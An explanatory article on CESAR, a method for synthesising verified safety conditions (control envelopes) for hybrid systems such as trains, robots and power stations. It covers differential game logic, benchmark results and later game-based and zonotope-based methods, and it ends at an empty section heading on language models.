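# Stefan Mitsch and CESAR: Control Envelope Synthesis via Angelic Refinements

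## What is a control envelope, and what did people have to work out by hand?

CESAR, short for Control Envelope Synthesis via Angelic Refinements, is an algorithm that helps engineers design safe control software for machines such as trains and robots. The engineer describes how the machine moves, which actions its controller can take and what must never happen. CESAR then computes the conditions under which each action is safe. Aditi Kabra, Jonathan Laurent, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer presented it in 2024 at TACAS, a conference on tools for building and analysing computer systems. Before CESAR, people had to work out these conditions by hand.

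### The train problem

*CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) explains the method with the example of a train at position p moving at speed v. The train's movement authority, the stretch of track that the signalling system has cleared for it, ends at point e. The train must stop before e because there may be other trains beyond it. The controller can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B. Up to T seconds may pass between decisions, and each choice stays in force until the next.

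Researchers call a model like this a hybrid system because it combines discrete decisions (accelerate, brake) with continuous motion described by differential equations. They call the continuous part the plant.

An example shows why the problem is harder than it looks. Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, accelerates at half that rate, and may have to wait 2 seconds for its next decision. Braking to a halt takes v²/(2B), or 200 metres. With 230 metres left, the train can still stop, but it must not accelerate, because 2 seconds later it would have 189 metres left and, at its new speed of 21 metres per second, would need 220.5 metres to stop. Accelerating is safe only if more than 261.5 metres remain.

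The 200-metre condition defines a controllable invariant, a set of safe states in which the controller always has an action (here, braking) that keeps the system inside the set. The 261.5-metre condition is an action guard, which determines when the controller may take a particular action.

A control envelope combines the actions and their guards to describe everything the controller may do in each state while staying safe. With 300 metres left, the train may either accelerate or brake, and the envelope deliberately leaves that choice open. One controller might choose to save energy and another to save time, and a single proof about the envelope covers both. *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023), a plain-language account of later train research, adds that a human driver or an existing control system can also operate within an envelope. This is useful because most industrial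 controllers are too complicated to verify directly. The envelope models only what affects safety, and a runtime monitor can check the full controller's decisions against it.

### Reading and checking the model

To prove anything about the train, one needs a language precise enough for a computer to check. Kabra and her co-authors use differential dynamic logic, or dL, which Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, introduces informally. Here is their train model, with names in capitals where the conditions are still missing:

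```
A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ START →
[ { ( (?GO; a := A) ∪ (?BRAKE; a := −B) ) ;
    t := 0 ; {p′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
  }* ] (e − p > 0)
```

The signs ∧ and → mean "and" and "implies". An assignment such as a := A sets the acceleration instantly. A test such as ?GO discards the run if the condition is false and otherwise lets it continue. ∪ means a choice between two branches, and a semicolon puts one step after another. The inner braces contain the plant, where position changes at rate v, speed at rate a and the clock t at rate 1, for as long as the conditions after the & sign stay true. The star means that the loop repeats any number of times.

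The square brackets mean that the safety condition following them holds after every possible run of the program inside them. Since a run may end at any moment of the motion, the condition must hold throughout the journey. The whole formula means that if the physical assumptions and START hold at the outset, the train never reaches e, whichever permitted choices the controller makes.

Because of the rule about discarded runs, the formula is true even if GO and BRAKE are both "false", in which case no run survives the first decision and the train isn't allowed to do anything. Kabra and colleagues therefore also require at least one guard to be true wherever the assumptions and START hold. A good envelope must also be permissive, which this requirement doesn't guarantee. In the slides for the TACAS talk, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2024) give the example of a guard that never lets the train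 accelerate, and label it "Safe" but "Not Useful".

KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for dL, checks that a formula follows from the logic's axioms. It breaks a claim about a moving system into smaller claims until only arithmetic remains, then passes the arithmetic to separate decision procedures. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, which is a condition that is true at the start, remains true after each pass through the loop and implies safety. With an invariant, a finite proof covers infinitely many speeds, positions and values of A, B and T, which no set of test runs can do. The proof is about the model, and KeYmaera X does not check whether the model's differential equations describe a real train.

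Mitsch is one of the developers of the KeYmaera X prover. According to DePaul University's *Stefan Mitsch* page, he joined the university's School of Computing in September 2023, after working as a Senior Systems Scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. His DePaul-hosted publication list includes the 2015 paper that introduced KeYmaera X, which he wrote with Nathan Fulton, the first author, and three others. He also co-wrote CESAR, whose first author is Kabra. Mitsch and Platzer co-chaired Kabra's doctoral thesis committee.

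### Finding the conditions by hand

Without synthesis, the designer guesses the conditions, attempts a proof, finds out why it fails, repairs the conditions and tries again. A first guess can easily be wrong, as Platzer's textbook example of a bouncing ball shows. Platzer first writes a formula for the seemingly obvious claim that a ball dropped from height H stays between the ground and H. The formula is false because it doesn't rule out a ball thrown upward at the start, or gravity that points the wrong way. Platzer fixes it by adding assumptions about the starting speed, gravity and the bounce.

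For real controllers, the cycle is much slower. Kabra's (2024) thesis proposal, *Verified Control Envelope Synthesis for Hybrid Systems*, describes an engineer spending many hours on careful mathematical reasoning, probably finding a subtle bug, and then having to fix the conditions and prove them again. Two train studies give more concrete examples of this work.

The older one concerns the European Train Control System, a standard for keeping trains apart. Platzer and Quesel (2009), in *European Train Control System*, built a model from the official specification and found that it did not always prevent collisions. The specification left out constraints needed for safety, such as how far before its limit a train must begin to brake.

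In the version of the standard that Platzer and Quesel studied, a track-side computer sends each train its movement authority by radio and can change it while the train is moving. An authority consists of a point e and a speed d that the train must not exceed beyond e (d = 0 means a full stop). They began with only the physics, asking from which states a train braking fully would respect the limit. Using the rules of the logic, they reduced this question to v² − d² ≤ 2b(e − p), where p is the train's position, v its speed and b its braking power. They then added the control decisions back one at a time, looking each time for the constraint that would preserve this condition.

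The track-side computer, it turned out, may change an authority only if a train has room to brake from the old speed limit to the new one between the old end point and the new. For the train itself, they needed the distance SB before e at which automatic braking must start:

SB ≥ (v² − d²)/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

Here ε is the longest reaction time, called T above. The first term is the braking distance. The rest is the distance the train covers while accelerating fully for time ε, plus the extra distance it needs to lose the speed it gained. Platzer and Quesel remark that this constraint is not obvious from the model but can be explained in retrospect. With d = 0, the constraint rearranges into the 261.5-metre condition from the example.

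They also proved that the constraints on controllability and on the braking point are sharp, meaning that any violation leads to a concrete unsafe case. They showed that trains can still reach every point on the track if the track-side computer grants the authority, which rules out a system that is safe only because nothing moves.

The proofs needed little human help. KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, completed the main safety proof in about 250 seconds without user interaction, and it carried out more than 91% of the proof steps automatically across all the properties. People still had to decide which questions to ask, and in what order, until they found the right constraints. Kabra and colleagues later called this process "systematic but manual".

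A more realistic train made both halves of the job harder. The 2009 study had allowed for bounded disturbances such as wind, but it did not model slopes, curves, resistance that grows with speed, or air brakes that take time to build up force. Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, included all of these, using the freight-train model of the US rail regulator. (An earlier proof by Mitsch and colleagues, from 2017, had covered the regulator's model without slopes and curves.)

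Their guard compares the distance left with an upper bound on the distance the train would need if it accelerated for one more control period and then braked to a halt. If the bound is too low, the train may overshoot, and if it is too high, the train stops early and wastes track. The three researchers had to invent polynomial bounds because, even without air brakes, the exact solution of the equations involves trigonometric functions, and no procedure can settle every arithmetic question about those.

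The simplest bound assumes the steepest permitted descent everywhere and no resistance. It has the same form as the 2009 condition, with the pull of the slope added to the acceleration and subtracted from the braking power. To tighten it, they used the fact that a railway's gradient changes gradually. But how much the slope can change within T seconds depends on the train's speed, and the speed depends on the slope. To get around this circularity, they derived a crude upper bound on the speed from the steepest-descent assumption, used it to bound the slope, and used that to get a tighter bound on the speed. They could have repeated these steps, but each repetition lengthens the proof and tightens the bound by less.

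With air brakes, pressure takes time to travel along the brake pipe, so they split the motion into three cases, according to whether the brakes have reached full force, will reach it before the train stops, or will not. For resistance, they used a Taylor polynomial, an approximation built from the current rate of change. This gives a valid upper bound only while the train can still gain speed, so they kept an earlier bound as a fallback. To prove the approximation safe, they imagined a "ghost train" that always accelerates under the worst slope and curve, and showed that the real train never goes faster than it.

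People derived the bounds, and KeYmaera X checked the results. The proof took 2,545 lines of instructions for the prover, according to Kabra's slides *Train Verification and Control Envelope Synthesis* (2023), which label the case study "Human Effort Intensive".

The effort led to a verified controller that stopped a simulated train closer to its limit without overshooting. On a run through a dip in the track at 60 miles per hour, it stopped the train 332 feet short. An existing braking algorithm stopped it 2,021 feet short with a generous safety margin and overshot by 9 feet without that margin. Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer chose this limit because it was difficult (the existing algorithm underestimated the stopping distance at 19 of about 400 limits they tried), so the figures show what can go wrong, not what happens on a typical run.

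### What CESAR takes over

CESAR automates the search for the conditions. The user still writes the model, and the algorithm fills in the names in capitals. For the simple train, the division looks like this:

| Part of the model | Who supplies it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Physical assumptions | User | A, B and T are positive; v is never negative |
| Actions | User | a := A or a := −B |
| Differential equations | User | p′ = v, v′ = a, for at most T seconds at a time |
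| Safety requirement | User | e − p > 0 |
| START | CESAR | e − p > v²/(2B) |
| GO | CESAR | e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) |
| BRAKE | CESAR | true: the train may always brake |

The user's part has to fit a template. In each round the controller picks from a finite list of actions, and then the plant runs for at most T seconds. An action cannot directly change a variable in the safety requirement, so a controller cannot keep the train safe by assigning it a new position.

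Kabra and colleagues justify this division by arguing that engineers are good at describing a system and listing its possible actions, but that the exact safety conditions are much harder to work out. The European study supports this, since its simple model of train motion was easy to write down and the difficulty was in finding the missing constraints. The American study supports it less well, because writing a usable model was also a large part of the work. The researchers had to represent slopes and curves that nobody knows at the time of the proof, and to split the braking motion into cases. CESAR leaves that kind of work to the user. In 2024, Kabra named the American controller as a target for future synthesis tools.

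## How does CESAR fill in the missing conditions?

CESAR treats the control problem as a game between the controller and its environment. The controller picks an action, the environment decides how long the action stays in force (up to T seconds), and then the controller picks again. The environment wins if the system ever becomes unsafe. The controller cannot win from some states, such as when a train is 100 metres from its limit but needs 200 metres to stop. The states from which a perfect controller could keep the system safe forever make up the largest controllable invariant. Once CESAR has a formula for this set, it can derive the guards, which allow any action that is certain to keep the system inside the set until the next decision.

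### The game and its players

Kabra and colleagues write the game in differential game logic (dGL), an extension of dL that Platzer presents in *Differential Game Logic* (2014). Its programs look much like those of dL, but every choice belongs to one of two players, Angel and Demon. Angel makes the choices marked ∪ and decides how long a differential equation runs and when a loop ends. Demon makes the choices marked ∩. The formula [α]φ is true in the states from which Demon has a winning strategy, a way of playing the game α that makes φ true at the end whatever Angel does. The formula ⟨α⟩φ means the same with the players swapped.

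In CESAR, Demon plays the controller and Angel plays the environment, so here Demon is the one trying to keep the system safe.

The earlier meaning of the square brackets is a special case. In the train model every choice belonged to Angel, so Demon could win only if the safety condition held after every possible run. dL discards a run that fails a test, while the game counts it as a loss for Angel.

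Kabra and colleagues give a small example:

```
[ (v := 1 ∩ v := −1) ; {x′ = v} ] (x ≠ 0)
```

Demon picks a direction, and Angel then decides how long the object moves. If x is positive, Demon sends the object up, and if x is negative, down, so Angel can never bring it to 0. If x is 0, Angel wins by letting the object move for zero seconds. The formula is therefore true exactly when x ≠ 0.

For the train, the largest controllable invariant is

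```
[ ( (a := A ∩ a := −B) ; plant )* ] (e − p > 0)
```

Compared with the engineer's model, the guards are gone and ∪ has become ∩, which gives the choice of action to the controller. For any list of actions act₁, act₂ and so on, the optimal invariant and the optimal guard for each action are

```
I_opt   ≡  [ ( (act₁ ∩ act₂ ∩ …) ; plant )* ] safe
G_opt,i ≡  [ actᵢ ; plant ] I_opt
```

Angel may end the loop after any round. As Platzer explains, Demon therefore has to be in a winning state however many rounds are played.

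No controllable invariant can be larger than I_opt. From any state in a controllable invariant, Demon can win by choosing an action in each round that keeps the system inside the invariant, so every such state belongs to I_opt. I_opt is itself a controllable invariant, because a player who follows a winning strategy is still in a winning position after the first move. Kabra and colleagues rank envelopes first by the size of the invariant and then by how much the guards allow, and they prove that this pair of formulas ranks highest.

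### Why the formula is not yet an answer

A monitor on board a train cannot use I_opt directly, because it would have to solve the whole game at every decision. It needs an arithmetic formula that it can evaluate using the current speed and position. The rules of dGL translate most programs into arithmetic piece by piece, but the rule for loops only splits off one round and leaves the same loop behind, so the translation never finishes. Platzer proved that for hybrid games in general, computing a winning region round by round may take "transfinitely many steps", meaning that even infinitely many rounds may not complete it. An arithmetic formula for the optimal envelope is also not guaranteed to exist.

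CESAR therefore replaces the game with one that is easier to solve and at least as hard for Demon to win. This replacement, which Kabra and colleagues call a refinement, typically removes some of Demon's options. If Demon can win with fewer options, the same strategy also wins the original game, so the new region contains only states from which Demon can win it. The region may leave out states that a more sophisticated controller could handle, making the envelope stricter than necessary.

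The smaller region must also be a controllable invariant. Otherwise the system might leave it after one round and enter a state where the envelope allows no action. Kabra and colleagues prove that both of their refinements produce regions with this property.

### One action, held forever

In the first refinement, Demon chooses a single action at the start and holds it forever. The choice may depend on the state. CESAR then replaces the endless loop of rounds with one run of the plant that has no time limit.

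That replacement is valid only if the action is permanent, which means that repeating it after the plant has run makes no difference:

```
(act ; plant ; act)  ≡  (act ; plant)
```

Setting a := −B a second time changes nothing, so braking is permanent. An action such as a := a − 1 would not be permanent, because the train would brake harder each time the controller repeated it, and the motion would depend on how often Angel interrupted. When the controller repeats a permanent action, the train keeps moving under the same equations, so the separate stretches of motion are equivalent to a single long one. If a system has no permanent actions, this first region is empty.

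For the train, Demon can hold either of two actions. Accelerating forever takes the train past any limit, so it contributes nothing. Braking forever gives

```
[ a := −B ; {p′ = v, v′ = a & v ≥ 0} ] (e − p > 0)
```

After t seconds of braking, the train's speed is v − Bt and it has travelled vt − Bt²/2. The remaining distance e − p must exceed the distance travelled for every t until the train halts. The distance travelled is greatest when the train halts, at t = v/B, where it equals v²/(2B). The invariant is therefore e − p > v²/(2B), and this condition goes into START. The restriction to one action excludes no safe states here, because if braking forever cannot stop the train in time, no other strategy can.

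### Allowing a few switches

Other systems are safe only if the controller changes its action at the right moment. Kabra and colleagues give the example of a robot that can move left or down at a constant speed V. It is in a horizontal corridor that extends right without limit and has a dead end on the left. To the right of the dead end, a passage of the same width, 2R, leads down without limit. Holding one action forever is safe only in this passage, because elsewhere the robot eventually reaches the dead end if it keeps going left, or a wall if it keeps going down. But a robot to the right of the passage can stay safe by going left until it reaches the opening and then turning down.

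The second refinement, bounded unrolling, lets Demon switch up to n times before settling on one action. CESAR builds the regions one switch at a time:

```
I⁰    ≡  the states where one action, held forever, is safe
Iⁿ⁺¹  ≡  Iⁿ, plus the states from which one more action leads safely into Iⁿ
```

For each extra action, Demon also chooses a time θ at which to switch. Angel controls the timing of the controller's turns, so Demon is only guaranteed a turn at some moment between θ and θ + T. The system must stay safe throughout, and it must be inside Iⁿ whenever that turn comes.

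During that window the robot may travel a distance of VT. It is guaranteed a chance to act while it is over the opening only if VT < 2R. (This inequality is reversed in one sentence of the published paper, but it is correct in the formula and the diagram's caption.) For example, if the passage is 2 metres wide and the robot moves at half a metre per second, it won't miss the opening with a delay of 1 second, but it could with a delay of 5 seconds. When VT < 2R, I¹ contains the downward passage and the whole corridor except the dead end. Otherwise, I¹ is no larger than I⁰.

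A second switch adds no states to the robot's region. CESAR can then stop, because when one more switch adds no states, even more switches won't add any.

In this refined game, Demon plans a waiting time, whereas the real controller must make a new decision at least every T seconds. Kabra and colleagues show that the controller can still follow the plan by repeating its chosen action at each turn before θ. Because the action is permanent, repeating it does not change the motion, and the plan continues with a shorter wait.

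The paper's example of a system that needs two switches is a power station. It can charge its store or distribute power, and it must deliver 3,000 joules before a deadline without emptying the store. Charging adds 7 million joules per second. Distributing drains 200,000 joules per second, of which 150,000 count towards the 3,000 and the rest are lost to electrical resistance. The controller may have to wait up to 1 second for its next turn.

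- With no switches, the station is safe only if it has already met its quota, in which case it can charge forever. Distributing forever would empty any store.
- With one switch, it can distribute until it meets the quota and then charge. Delivering the 3,000 joules takes just 0.02 seconds, but the controller may get its turn up to a second late, so the station needs more than 204,000 joules in store to begin with.
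- With two switches, it can charge first, then distribute, then charge again. This saves even a nearly empty station, as long as the deadline is more than about 1.05 seconds away. It needs about 0.03 seconds to charge and 0.02 seconds to deliver, and it has to allow a full second for the late turn in between.

The same thresholds appear in the formula that CESAR synthesized. The two-switch region is optimal.

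### From the invariant to the guards

Whichever region CESAR has reached, it computes the guards in the same way. An action is allowed if, after the action and up to T seconds of motion, the system is certain to be still inside the region. For acceleration, this means

```
[ a := A ; plant ] (e − p > v²/(2B))
```

The full T seconds are the most demanding case, and they give the guard listed earlier for GO:

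e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

For braking, the same calculation gives the invariant again, so the guard can be "true". The braking distance shrinks by exactly as much as the train moves forward, so a train that had room to stop before still has room afterwards.

Suppose the train from the earlier example still moves at 20 metres per second but waits at most 1 second between decisions instead of 2. The invariant still begins at 200 metres, but the threshold for accelerating falls from 261.5 metres to 20 + 0.25 + 210.125 = 230.375 metres. Between 200 and 230.375 metres, the train may only brake. A controller that decides more often can therefore accelerate for longer, although the set of states it can keep safe is the same.

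The robot's timing condition ensures that it can go left when it has no other option. With x measured from the middle of the downward passage, the robot's guard lets it go left if x > −R + VT, so that it cannot overshoot the opening before its next turn. A robot to the right of the opening may be too close to the lower wall to go down, so it can only go left. Since its x is at least R, the guard is certain to allow this only if VT < 2R.

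### Turning the game into arithmetic

Each of these steps ends with a loop-free formula of dGL, which a procedure called `reduce` translates into arithmetic. A choice by Demon becomes "or", because one good option is enough, and a choice by Angel becomes "and", because Demon has to cope with all of them. An assignment becomes a substitution. A differential equation becomes its solution, with "for every t ≥ 0" in front. In the small example from the beginning, this produces

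(for every t ≥ 0, x + t ≠ 0) or (for every t ≥ 0, x − t ≠ 0).

Quantifier elimination then removes the "for every" and leaves x > 0 or x < 0, a formula that a monitor can check by substituting a number for x.

In practice, quantifier elimination is the bottleneck. Its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the input, and its output is often long and repetitive. These problems compound because CESAR feeds the output of one call into the next. The implementation therefore simplifies formulas between steps as well as at the end, and it cannot solve one of the benchmarks without the intermediate simplification.

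Some differential equations have no solution that this kind of arithmetic can express, such as those for a parachutist's fall, whose solution involves hyperbolic functions. For such equations, `reduce` calls Pegasus, a tool that searches for conditions that stay true throughout the motion if they are true at the start. If such a condition also implies the desired result, requiring it is safe. It may be stricter than necessary, so `reduce` marks its answer as inexact.

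If the answer is inexact, CESAR also tests whether at least one guard is true in every state of the computed region. This test is needed because the proofs that the regions are controllable invariants apply to the exact regions, and an approximation may exclude states that an action would lead to. Each guard still guarantees that its action keeps the system inside the region, even if the guard is too strict, so an envelope that passes the test is safe and always leaves the controller an action. If the test fails, CESAR does not output the envelope and goes on to the next round of unrolling, up to the user's limit.

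### Has it found everything?

So far, nothing rules out that a better strategy could save some of the states outside the invariant. To settle this, Kabra and colleagues look at the game from the other side. dGL games have no draws, and Platzer proved that from each state exactly one of the players has a winning strategy. An invariant I is therefore the largest possible if Angel can win from every state outside it:

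```
assumptions ∧ ¬I  →  ⟨ ( (act₁ ∩ act₂ ∩ …) ; plant )* ⟩ ¬safe
```

This formula also contains a loop, so CESAR's optimality test approximates Angel's winning region from within. It starts from states that Angel is known to win and adds those from which she can reach them in one more round. If the growing region and I together cover every state, I is optimal. But each round extends the region by at most T seconds of motion, and a very fast train that has just passed its last chance to brake may travel much longer than that before it reaches the limit. Since the model doesn't bound the train's speed, no fixed number of rounds covers every case.

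The remedy is to look for an action that is always at least as good as the others. Kabra and colleagues compare two copies of the system using a numerical measure of safety. One copy always takes the candidate action, and the other may take any action. If the first copy starts at least as safe as the second and always remains so, the candidate is "uniformly optimal". A second condition ensures that no other action could end the motion sooner. Demon can then use only the candidate action without any disadvantage, and Angel's side of the game becomes much easier to solve.

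Platzer and Quesel had used the same idea in their study of the European train system. They showed that a train outside the invariant fails even if it brakes, and assumed that the option to accelerate could not help. The CESAR paper gives a general theorem for such arguments. It also describes a heuristic for finding suitable measures, which can automatically prove that the robot's region is optimal. In the published experiments, however, the researchers worked out the optimality tests by hand and automated only the synthesis.

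CESAR can output several envelopes as it allows more switches, and it gives each a label:

| Label | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| sound | The envelope is safe, but may be stricter than necessary |
| k-optimal | It is safe and covers every state that permanent actions can keep safe with at most k switches |
| ω-optimal | The same, for any finite number of switches |
| optimal | It is as permissive as any safe envelope can be |

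Kabra explains in her thesis proposal that if the equations have polynomial solutions, CESAR always finishes with at least a k-optimal envelope, where k is the user's limit on switches. CESAR labels the envelope ω-optimal if it stops because one more switch adds no states. It labels an envelope "optimal" only if the envelope passes the test against Angel.

The difference between the last two labels can be large. Kabra and colleagues mention a car that has to drive around a circular race track at constant speed. Suppose it can either go straight or turn more sharply than the track. It can stay on the track forever by alternating between the two, but it will eventually leave the track if it stops switching. No finite number of switches is enough, so every region CESAR computes is empty. The label "ω-optimal" would be correct for that empty region, even though a safe strategy exists.

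Kabra and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that a fallback is normally meant to bring a system to a safe stop rather than drive it indefinitely. That is reasonable for trains, but not for a vehicle that cannot stop. In *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) later solved a problem that requires endless switching, using a more general method in which Angel plays the controller.

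## Which control problems can CESAR and its successors solve?

CESAR solves small problems that fit its template, usually in under a minute. For the 2024 paper, Kabra and colleagues compiled eight benchmarks that need different control strategies and ran them on a laptop. In the table, "switching" marks problems that need unrolling, and "equations" marks those whose differential equations have no solution that CESAR's arithmetic can express.

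| Benchmark | Task | Synthesis | Proof in KeYmaera X | Optimal | Special difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Stop before the end of the movement authority | 14 s | 9 s | Yes | – |
| Sled | Swerve left or right around a wall | 20 s | 8 s | Yes | – |
| Intersection | Cross before the light turns red, or stop before the crossing | 49 s | 44 s | Yes | – |
| Parachute | Keep the falling speed below a limit | 46 s | 8 s | No | Equations |
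| Curvebot | Steer a car around an obstacle | 26 s | 9 s | No | Equations |
| Coolant | Absorb enough heat without discharging too much water | 49 s | 20 s | Yes | Switching |
| Corridor | Turn into a side passage before a dead end | 20 s | 8 s | Yes | Switching |
| Power station | Meet a quota without emptying the store | 26 s | 17 s | Yes | Switching |

KeYmaera X proved all eight envelopes safe, which guards against bugs in the synthesis code. The "optimal" column has weaker support because the researchers did the optimality tests by hand. They also chose the suite themselves to cover a variety of strategies, so the table shows what kinds of problem CESAR can solve, but not what proportion of the problems engineers meet in practice it can solve.

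### What a non-optimal envelope loses

In the parachute benchmark, a jumper falls at speed v, which changes at rate g − rv², where g is gravity and r is air resistance. The jumper may open the parachute once, which changes r to p, and must stay below speed m until landing. For any fixed r, the speed approaches the terminal velocity √(g/r), rising if it starts below that value and falling if it starts above.

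The condition that Pegasus finds here is that a jumper who is no faster than the terminal velocity will stay that way. This is enough for safety if the terminal velocity is below m. The guard for opening the parachute becomes

m > √(g/p) and pv² ≤ g.

The published formulas can forbid every action even when one is safe. Let g = 10, p = 0.4, r = 0.1 and m = 8, so that the terminal velocity is 10 with the parachute closed and 5 with it open. A jumper falling at speed 7 could safely open the parachute, because the speed would then drop towards 5. But the guard forbids opening it because 7 is more than 5. Staying in free fall isn't allowed either, so a monitor would reject both actions.

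The guard for staying in free fall is also too strict. It requires the terminal velocity with the parachute closed to be below the limit, but that velocity is 10 and the limit is 8. A jumper at speed 2 must therefore open the parachute immediately. If the next decision were at most half a second away, the jumper could safely wait, since the speed would still be below 7 by then.

CESAR's solution loses less in Curvebot, where a car moves at constant speed, can turn left, turn right or go straight, and must avoid a single point. CESAR finds the largest possible invariant, which contains every position except the obstacle itself. This invariant works because the left and right turns follow two circles that touch only at the car's position, so the obstacle can lie on at most one of them and the car can stay on the other forever. Only the guards for turning are too strict, because they forbid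 a turn if the obstacle lies anywhere on the full circle, even if the car could change direction long before reaching it.

### The cost of long formulas

Curvebot also shows how much CESAR's running time depends on the length of its formulas. Without simplification, the first invariant that CESAR computes for it is several lines of conditions on position and velocity, which together are equivalent to "x and y are not both 0". When Kabra and colleagues let CESAR pass the long version to the next quantifier elimination, the benchmark timed out after 20 minutes. With the short version, that elimination took 70 milliseconds and the whole synthesis took 26 seconds.

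The simplifier combines Mathematica's built-in function with custom rules and Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetic formulas. It also shortens the final answers, by 92% for the coolant system and 85% for the corridor, but only 5% for the parachute. Some answers remain hard to read. For the intersection, the researchers needed about ten abbreviations to write down the guard for coasting.

Simplification doesn't remove the bottleneck. Kabra and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had avoided the bottleneck by choosing examples with interesting control problems over ones with complex dynamics.

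### Games without a fixed template

CESAR also cannot solve problems that its template cannot represent, such as those with another driver, a goal that the controller must reach, or a controller that chooses a number instead of picking from a list. In *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, Kabra and colleagues dropped the template and let the user write any game in dGL. Angel now plays the controller and Demon plays the environment.

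The new method represents an envelope as a subvalue map. A game in dGL consists of smaller games, such as a choice, a stretch of motion or a loop. The map gives each smaller game a formula for states from which Angel can win the rest of the game. It is called "subvalue" because the formula may leave out some winning states. At each decision, Angel may take any option that leads to a state satisfying the formula for the next step.

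The algorithm fills in the map backwards, starting from the last step. Suppose Angel needs x to be positive at the end, and in the last step Demon moves x at velocity v for as long as he likes. Before that step, Angel needs x > 0 and v ≥ 0. If the second-to-last step lowers v by 1, she needs x > 0 and v ≥ 1 before it.

At a loop, the algorithm has to guess an invariant, then compute the map for the loop's body and check whether the invariant holds. CESAR's two refinements are among its ways of guessing. Because it checks each guess afterwards, actions no longer have to be permanent.

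Loops that Angel can end need an extra check. Suppose she must reach x ≥ 0 by repeatedly adding or subtracting 1. If the envelope allowed only subtraction, she would always have a move, but starting from −1 she would never finish. The algorithm therefore requires the envelope to always leave her a way to finish in finitely many steps. She does not have to take it, and may keep adding and subtracting forever. Kabra and colleagues, who presented the work at the programming-languages conference OOPSLA in October 2026, accordingly state in their conference abstract that a player who follows the envelope "never loses", not that she always wins.

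They tested the method on five new problems, none of which CESAR can solve. The times are from the August 2025 preprint:

| Problem | Time | Why CESAR cannot solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that must reach a target area without leaving a square | 21 s | There is a goal to reach |
| Event-triggered train | 23 s | The controller decides when to intervene |
| Highway driving | 91 s | The car ahead may brake at any time |
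| Surgical robot | 168 s | The controller chooses any damping factor from 0 upwards |
| Vehicle on a closed track that may never stop | 233 s | It must switch direction endlessly |

The event-triggered train no longer has to wait up to T seconds for its next decision, so it can accelerate until the remaining distance equals its braking distance and brake at exactly that moment. In the earlier example of a train at 20 metres per second, this lowers the threshold for accelerating from 261.5 metres to 200. The researchers require a minimum amount of time to pass in each round, because Angel could otherwise avoid every collision by interrupting the motion infinitely often so that time never passes.

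The highway result shows how much an envelope depends on its model. According to the computed condition, the controlled car can avoid a collision if it is behind the other car and no faster. This is needlessly strict on a real road, where a car half a kilometre behind can be a little faster and still stop in time. But in the published model, a braking car doesn't stop at speed zero. The car ahead can brake into reverse and keep gaining speed backwards, and a faster follower may never be able to match its velocity.

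The new method also found the same envelopes as CESAR for the eight older benchmarks, in 12 to 311 seconds. CESAR took 15 to 312 seconds in this comparison. Its times were mostly longer than in 2024 on the same type of laptop, so small differences in these times mean little. A more serious limitation is that the program generates candidate invariants using a library of rewriting rules, and a new kind of problem may need a new rule.

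### Numerical methods

Numerical methods avoid quantifier elimination. Many divide the possible states into a grid and calculate which actions are safe in each cell. The result, often called a safety shield, serves the same purpose as a control envelope. Such methods can handle motion that is hard to analyse with formulas, but the grid grows quickly with the number of quantities. With 100 steps for each quantity, a grid for the train's remaining distance and speed has 10,000 cells. If A, B and T were also left unspecified, it would need 10 billion. CESAR's formula covers every value of all five, and its corridor can be infinitely long, which no finite grid allows. Kabra and colleagues also point out that replacing continuous motion with a grid can lose the formal guarantee.

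When all the numbers are known, a specialised tool can do better than the symbolic methods. One such tool, NYCS, describes regions as polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces. It does not accept symbolic parameters, and it solved none of CESAR's eight benchmarks or the five new problems. Kabra and colleagues then compared the tools on the type of problem NYCS was built for. A quadcopter flies forward at a fixed speed and can go up or down, but it must wait at least a second between choices. It has to reach a safe area without hitting the ground or any obstacle.

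The researchers generated 25 versions of the quadcopter problem with random speeds and up to five obstacles. NYCS solved all 25, the game-based method solved 17, and CESAR solved none because the problem doesn't fit its template. The game-based method reached the 20-minute limit on each of the other eight. It took a couple of seconds on the easiest versions with one obstacle, but much longer when several obstacles interacted, for example by forming a pocket from which the quadcopter could go neither up nor down.

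*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. (Platzer is a co-author, but Mitsch is not.) A numerical tool finds the envelope, and KeYmaera X then proves it safe. The tool works with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points that can be reached from a centre point by adding a fixed list of vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Two vectors in a plane usually give a parallelogram.

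The envelope is a zonotope of states paired with control inputs. Because the numerical tool rounds its calculations and its code is unverified, its answer is not yet a proof. The pipeline converts the numbers into exact fractions, after which KeYmaera X has to establish two facts about a single control period:

- The system stays safe throughout the period.
- At the end of the period, the envelope still contains an input for the state that the system has reached.

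A proof rule extends these facts to any number of periods. The pipeline proves the facts by enclosing the motion in a Taylor model, which is a polynomial approximation with a proven error bound, and enclosing that model in another zonotope. It then has to show that one zonotope lies inside another. A numerical solver finds a way to build the inner zonotope from the vectors of the outer one, and KeYmaera X only has to check that construction. Quantifier elimination would be too slow because the zonotopes typically have ten to twenty vectors. A small margin makes up for the solver's rounding errors.

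The two published examples, a moving point mass and a jet engine, do not yet demonstrate the whole pipeline. Hellwig and colleagues used a plot to check by eye that the zonotopes lay inside one another, and they note that their theorem could supply the formal proof. Their Taylor models also leave out the disturbances that the numerical tool allowed for. Each envelope holds only for specific parameter values, such as a mass of 1 kilogram and a control period of 0.1 seconds.

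### Letting a language model guess

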